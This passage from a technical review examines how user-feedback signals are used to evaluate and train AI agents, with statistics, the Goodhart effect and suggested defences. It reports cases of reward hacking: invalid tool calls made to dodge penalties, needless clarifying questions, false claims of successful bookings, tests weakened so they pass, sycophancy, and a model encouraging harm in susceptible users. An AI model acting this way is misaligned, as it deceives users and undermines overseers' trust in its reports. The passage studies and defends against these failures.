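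The intervals also have to allow for differences between users. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, studied 8,537 turns by 1,136 users of SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their team operates. They randomly split the users in half 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures. Because the splits were random, any significant difference was a false alarm. Treating every turn as independent produced at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. A few heavy users could shift a half's average considerably. Grouping turns by user and adjusting the thresholds reduced the rate to 4.5%.

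The corrected test was much less sensitive. Users repeated their requests in 13.6% of cases, and the test could reliably detect only a rise of at least 18.1 percentage points. Many products may have too few users to detect modest changes with a signal like this.

### Combining several weak signals

Unlike *TRACE*, which acts on the highest single score, a logistic model adds up the evidence from several signals, using weights learned from labelled sessions. For example, a team might obtain

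log odds of failure = −2.44 + 1.10 × reworded + 0.69 × interrupted + 1.39 × undone.

The odds of failure are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. Each signal counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. In this model, a reworded request multiplies the odds by about 3, an interruption by 2 and an undone edit by 4.

| Signals in the session | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
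| Interruption | 15% |
| Reworded request | 21% |
| Undone edit | 26% |
| Reworded request and undone edit | 51% |
| All three | 68% |

The team has to fit the signals' weights jointly, because users who interrupt the agent often reword their request straight afterwards, and fitting each weight separately would count that one complaint twice. The 80 failures in the worked example would be enough to estimate only a handful of weights.

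A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual failure rates, so that about 20% of the sessions it rates at 20% fail. To check this, the team groups newly labelled sessions by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with its actual failure rate. A model can rank sessions well and still fail this check. If an update halved the odds of failure in every kind of session, the old model would still rank them in the right order, but it would give 51% to sessions that now had a 34% chance of failure. Subtracting 0.69 from the model's constant would correct this.

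Bodhwani and colleagues adjusted a judge's scores for the type of simulated customer. The adjustment raised the scores' correlation with real success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to fit it, but the correlation was only 0.68 for customer types left out of the fitting. A team should therefore test both the weights and any later adjustment on sessions not used to fit them.

Combined signals may still predict very little. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) used 15 features of sessions with the coding agent OpenHands to predict users' ratings from 1 to 5. The features included the user's mood, the number of messages and whether the agent pushed its code to the shared repository. Logistic regression reached a correlation of 0.24 with the ratings. A more complex model reached 0.29, which explains about 8% of the variation. Three language models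 that read the full sessions did worse, at 0.14 to 0.23. The ratings measure satisfaction, so the features might predict correctness better or worse.

The researchers then used predicted ratings for the roughly 95% of sessions that users hadn't rated. They corrected the predictions' average error using the rated sessions, and report that this narrowed the intervals in their A/B tests by about 40%. That is surprisingly large, because with a correlation of 0.29 the standard formula gives a reduction of at most about 4% (1 − √(1 − 0.29²)). One possible explanation is that the model was predicting ratings it had seen in training.

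### How little testing there has been

Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 report the precision and recall of a named user signal against independent labels of agent failure. More often, researchers test whether a program can detect the signal, not whether the signal indicates failure. For example, Ren and Ahn's rule for finding repeated requests had 94% precision and 46% recall against labels of repeated requests, not failures. On Chinese conversations from WildChat, its precision fell to 75% and its recall to 21%. Another of their rules searched for a Chinese word for "human", but 87% of its matches were part of the word for "artificial intelligence".

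Ren and Ahn's data also allow something close to a real test. Their logs record whether the agent delivered an answer, regardless of how the user reacted, and 3.6% of turns failed by this standard. The user's next message repeated the request after 51.5% of failed turns and 12.6% of successful ones. Among turns with a next message, recall is therefore about 52%. If the 3.6% failure rate also holds for those turns, precision is

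0.036 × 0.515 / (0.036 × 0.515 + 0.964 × 0.126) = 13%.

A failure is nearly four times as likely when a request is repeated, but about seven in eight repeated requests follow a turn logged as successful.

The true precision is probably higher. In a sample of sessions, the delivery rules found only a third of the failures that a model found by reading the sessions. If failures are three times as common as the rules indicate, and users repeat requests just as often after the missed failures, precision rises to about 40%. Even then, an answer that arrives but is wrong may count as a success.

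Bodhwani and colleagues tested an even simpler signal, a conversation that breaks off before it is complete. Its recall was only 3.5% across 1,485 failed conversations with simulated customers. No published study seems to report both precision and recall for interruptions, refused permissions or swearing, measured against labels of agent failure made without seeing the user's reaction.

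## What happens when agents are trained or tuned on user signals

A signal that tracks failure well in a test can stop doing so once a developer starts tuning the agent to score better on it, a problem known as the Goodhart effect. The risk is greatest in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. It also arises when a team merely tries several prompts or settings and keeps the one that scores best.

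### How optimization breaks a signal

One cause is selecting on noise. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a coding agent's instructions on 20,000 sessions each, and all 20 are equally good. The signal from the earlier examples fires in 7.5% of sessions, with a standard error of about 0.19 percentage points per version. The lowest of the 20 measured rates is typically 1.87 standard errors below the average, so the apparent winner will have a rate near 7.15%. Because the signal's rate changes by only a quarter as much as the failure rate, the team would interpret this 0.35-point drop as a fall in failures from 10% to 8.6%.

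If some versions really are better, part of the winner's lead is real:

expected true lead = measured lead × τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ is the spread (standard deviation) of the versions' true rates and s is the standard error. When the two are equal, half of the measured lead is luck. Testing the winner again on new sessions gives a fair estimate.

An agent can also change the signal without changing its work. If a coding agent can't fix the login test, it might report that the test still fails or that login now works. The code is the same either way, but fewer users complain after the second report, so training the agent to reduce complaints favours the false report.

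Finally, a team can train an agent on a signal for so long that the signal no longer tracks quality. Suppose users keep small edits more often than large ones because small edits contain fewer unwanted changes. Training on kept edits at first teaches the agent to leave out changes nobody requested. With more training, the agent may start leaving out necessary changes too, for example by fixing the login on the website but not in the phone app.

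Meta measured this third effect in its chatbot using an explicit rating, the heart reaction, which users leave on about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They added its predictions to a reward that already covered helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions on live users.

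| Weight on hearts in the reward | Heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often left a heart at the end of a good conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The two trained versions learned to end conversations. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the more heavily trained one said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Helpfulness fell by about 0.4% for each 1% gain in hearts up to 9.7%, and by about 0.7% for each 1% after that.

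Before training, the signal looked excellent. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with how often live users gave hearts. Users who gave more hearts were also more likely to keep using the product. After training, hearts rose as predicted but were no longer associated with helpfulness. A test on existing sessions therefore can't establish that a signal is safe to train on.

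### A new model every five hours

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how users respond to it. Coding models mostly learn in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than the computer, and that training on live use avoids simulating either.

Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments models process) from sessions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely and runs the new version on CursorBench and other tests. If it finds no significant regression, it releases the new version to users, whose responses are used in the next cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours.

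Because the cycle is short, the data comes from a version close to the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on data from older versions would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh data is noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

In an A/B test, this training had the following effects on Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
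| Agent edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor's account doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error. The first two measures also closely resemble what the training rewards, so gains on them are better evidence that the training worked than that the code improved. As with the Keep Rate, an agent could achieve the same rise in persistence by attempting fewer edits. If 80% of its edits normally persist, skipping the riskiest 6% would be enough, assuming half of those would have persisted. The fall in latency is easier to interpret. The model is now out of date, since Cursor has released Composer 2 and then Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

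### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. In one, it began making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward.

A model can shift toward failures that aren't penalized without planning to, because the probabilities of all its possible actions add up to 100%. When training lowers the probability of penalized failures, it raises the total probability of everything else, including other failures. Cursor fixed this problem by treating broken tool calls as negative examples.

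In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of its reward came from its edits and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This was harder to fix because asking a clarifying question is sometimes the right thing to do.

A toy model illustrates the incentive. (The numbers are invented and are not Cursor's.) An edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and costs c if the user reverts it, while a question earns 0. If p is the chance that the user keeps the edit, the expected reward for editing is

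p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c.

This is above zero only if p exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 75% for c = 3. An agent with a 70% chance of fixing the login correctly would therefore ask a question, even if the request was clear. Cursor's simplified reward for Tab, described earlier, has the same form, but its smaller penalty puts the threshold at 25%.

This reward doesn't penalize asking too often. Jackson and colleagues describe the same flaw in their own reward, where the incentive to ask never reversed, and say the editing rate would have dropped sharply without a fix. They caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, but they don't give the new formula.

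In the toy model, a cost q for each needless question would help. Editing then beats asking if

(1 + c)p − c > −q, or p > (c − q)/(1 + c).

For c = 3 and q = 1, the threshold falls to 50%. If half of all requests have a chance between 50% and 75%, this change switches the agent from asking to editing on those requests, and small flaws in a reward can have equally large effects.

Somebody still has to decide which questions are needless. One alternative is to charge q for every question but reward the edit that follows it. If the user's answer raises the chance of a kept edit from p to p′, asking first is better when

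p′ − p > q/(1 + c).

With the same numbers, the agent should ask only if the answer would raise its chances by more than 25 percentage points. It would ask which of two databases to use, but not whether to begin.

Other signals discourage questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, notes that users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. Models trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over questions. Neither kept edits nor thumbs-ups measure whether a question was needed, so an agent can learn to ask too much or too little, depending on which signal is used.

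### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, since it can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects or scores data. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users with work to do are "less forgiving", so each exploit effectively alerts Cursor to a flaw.

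*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, similarly argues that users' actual responses are harder to exploit than a model's predictions of them. Training on actual responses raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on predictions. However, the rewards already took viewing time into account, so this result shows more effective optimization and doesn't measure exploitation.

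Cursor's experience only partly supports the argument. Its engineers monitored Composer's behaviour and noticed that it was asking too many questions, but they could have done the same in a simulation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes them doing so when the model, during simulated training, started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. Cursor's researchers added rewards to correct such habits.

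The bigger problem is that users can report only what they notice. Suppose the agent weakens the login test so that it passes, and the user notices with probability v. In the toy model, the edit earns 1 if the user keeps it unawares and costs c if the user catches the trick, so its expected reward is

(1 − v) − cv = 1 − (1 + c)v.

This is above zero if v is less than 1/(1 + c), which is 25% for c = 3. If an honest admission of failure gets zero reward, training will then favour the trick.

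In the multi-turn chats that Potts and Sudhof studied, users reacted to about half of the failures. At that rate, the trick would lose reward on average. But users catch some kinds of failure more often than others. If they catch 80% of misplaced buttons and 10% of security flaws, training will discourage misplaced buttons and encourage security flaws.

A larger penalty reduces this problem but makes the agent more timid:

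| Penalty for a reverted edit (c) | The agent edits only if its chance of a kept edit exceeds | A hidden failure pays if users notice less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |

Fast feedback also misses failures that appear late. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer currently receives users' feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a defect that appears weeks later does not affect the reward. They expect agents to take on longer tasks, which would make feedback rarer but clearer because users would judge a complete outcome. That would help with faults users can see in the finished work, but not with the weakened test.

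### High ratings for harmful answers

The best-documented case of such training going wrong involved explicit ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

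OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings were probably one of several causes. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

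OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release. Its offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted positively. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured much the same approval that the new reward encouraged.

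Implicit signals were misleading too. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that in tests of the April update, a version known internally as HH won because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned that HH was too sycophantic.

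Anthropic's data shows a similar pattern in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* examines conversations that could lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common of the three, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

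Ratings varied with whether users recognised the harm. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs still scored above average. Those in which users had acted against their values or adopted someone else's judgements, often with signs of regret, scored well below average. This is a correlation, and the users with false beliefs might have rated a better answer even higher. But it matches the toy model, in which harm is rewarded when users don't notice it and penalised when they do.

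Companies don't have to pass this bias on to their models. The same researchers tested a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them. Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts. Selecting answers this way didn't substantially change the share that were disempowering, so the preference model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for such answers nor corrected for it.

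### Models that target a few users

Harm can also be concentrated in a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one task, an agent tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error, so the agent learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

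The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The agent stopped lying about bookings, but it began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this subtler behaviour, which earned the same reward.

In another task, the model acted as a therapist. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. It learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This would be hard to see in the average approval rate. If 2% of users went from approving of half the replies to approving of 90%, and nobody else changed, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points, which a team would probably see as a small improvement.

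Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the model scored no worse on them than before training. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

These experiments are now too old to be a guide to any particular model, and their simulated users were given weaknesses that real people may not have. GPT-4o's sycophancy and the needless goodbyes from Meta's model later confirmed that training on real users' ratings can teach a model to please people even when that makes it less helpful. Neither case establishes that a model in public use learned to single out the few users who were susceptible.

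### Tuning without training

A team can make the same mistakes without training a model, by choosing among versions. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) discusses an experiment in which a bug caused Microsoft's Bing to show some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and more of them clicked on the adverts.

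Queries per user had seemed a sensible measure because people search more with an engine they like. But the number combines two things:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session.

More sessions suggest that people are choosing to come back, but more queries per session often mean that they are struggling. Message counts for a coding agent can mislead in the same way, since an agent that needs five attempts to fix a login will get more messages than one that needs only one.

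A customer-support team can similarly make it harder to reach a person without meaning to. Suppose 300 of 1,000 customers ask for a person, and version A transfers them all. Version B first suggests a help article and asks for more details, and 120 of the 300 give up. The containment rate rises from 70% to 82%, although the agent has solved no additional problems. A team that keeps whichever version has the higher containment rate will choose B.

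Choosing agents by success rate can reject the better one, because users change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that draft emails. A draft counts as a success if it is usable, which developers might infer from the user copying it. Each model starts with 100 users, who each make a routine request. Users who get an excellent draft then ask for something difficult, those who get a merely usable one make another routine request, and the rest leave.

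| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Routine drafts that are excellent | 10% | 80% |
| Difficult requests in the second round | 10 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Average success over both rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

Model B is at least as good on every kind of request, but it loses the A/B test because users trust it with harder work. A team that repeatedly picked the winners of such tests would favour agents that users trust only with easy jobs. Comparing the models on the same requests, or at least reporting success separately for easy and hard ones, would address this.

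### Defences

One defence is a held-out measure, which the team checks but leaves out of the reward. Cursor uses CursorBench this way before each release. Its tasks come from Cursor's own engineers. Alongside it, Cursor tests how the model handles ambiguous prompts, which is relevant to whether it asks needless questions. But a held-out measure can catch only the problems it tests for. OpenAI's offline tests, for example, missed sycophancy.

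Frequent releases can also let a slow decline go unnoticed. At one release every five hours, a model could go through more than 100 versions in a month. A loss of 0.05 percentage points per version is too small for most tests to detect, but 100 such losses add up to 5 points. Cursor looks for significant regressions from one version to the next, so it would also need to compare each new version with a fixed older one to catch this decline.

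Disagreement between measures can be a warning. Meta scored its chat characters with two reward models, one trained on internal conversations and the other on users' conversations. For the twelfth version, the model trained on users' conversations rated the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, while the model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

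To limit how hard it optimizes, Meta now aims to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%. Engagement rose again in the next three versions. The exact limit is based on one clear failure, so another product may need a different one. It also protects engagement, which isn't the same as quality.

Han and colleagues limited the pressure by lowering the weight on hearts. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes, but the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled. A lower weight reduces the unwanted behaviour but doesn't remove the incentive for it. To target the incentive itself, they suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, but they left this for future work.

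A team can also keep some signals out of training and use them only for monitoring. For example, if a coding agent learns from kept edits but not from interruptions, and kept edits rise while interruptions stay the same, the team has a reason to investigate. This works only if the team strictly limits those signals to monitoring. *CharacterFlywheel* treats predictions of whether users will give a thumbs-up or continue the chat as unsuitable for direct rewards, partly because users often give a thumbs-up to a pleasantry at the end of a chat. Meta still uses these predictions to help choose which replies go into the training data, which reduces the optimization pressure on those signals but doesn't remove it. Rejecting every new version that causes more interruptions would also mildly optimize the agent for fewer interruptions.

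Audits of unflagged sessions are the most direct defence, because they look for the failures that training on a signal would hide. In the worked example from the previous section, a signal flagged 500 of 10,000 sessions. Suppose that training halves this number while failures become harder to notice:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions | 500 | 250 |
| Failures among them | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
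| Unflagged sessions | 9,500 | 9,750 |
| Failures among them | 950 (10%) | 1,170 (12%) |
| All failures | 1,250 | 1,320 |
| Recall | 24% | 11% |

The agent fails more often, even though every number the team can see without an audit has improved or stayed the same. To detect the rise from 10% to 12% with reasonable confidence, reviewers would have to read about 2,000 unflagged sessions from each period, which would take more than 1,300 hours in total at the earlier review rate.

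A small random audit can therefore detect only large changes, and it may include very few of the users an agent serves worst. A team can learn more in the same time by reading more of the sessions where a hidden failure is most likely or would do the most harm, such as those where the agent claimed success without running a test. The team then has to weight the results, as in the earlier estimate of recall, before using them to judge whether the agent has improved overall.
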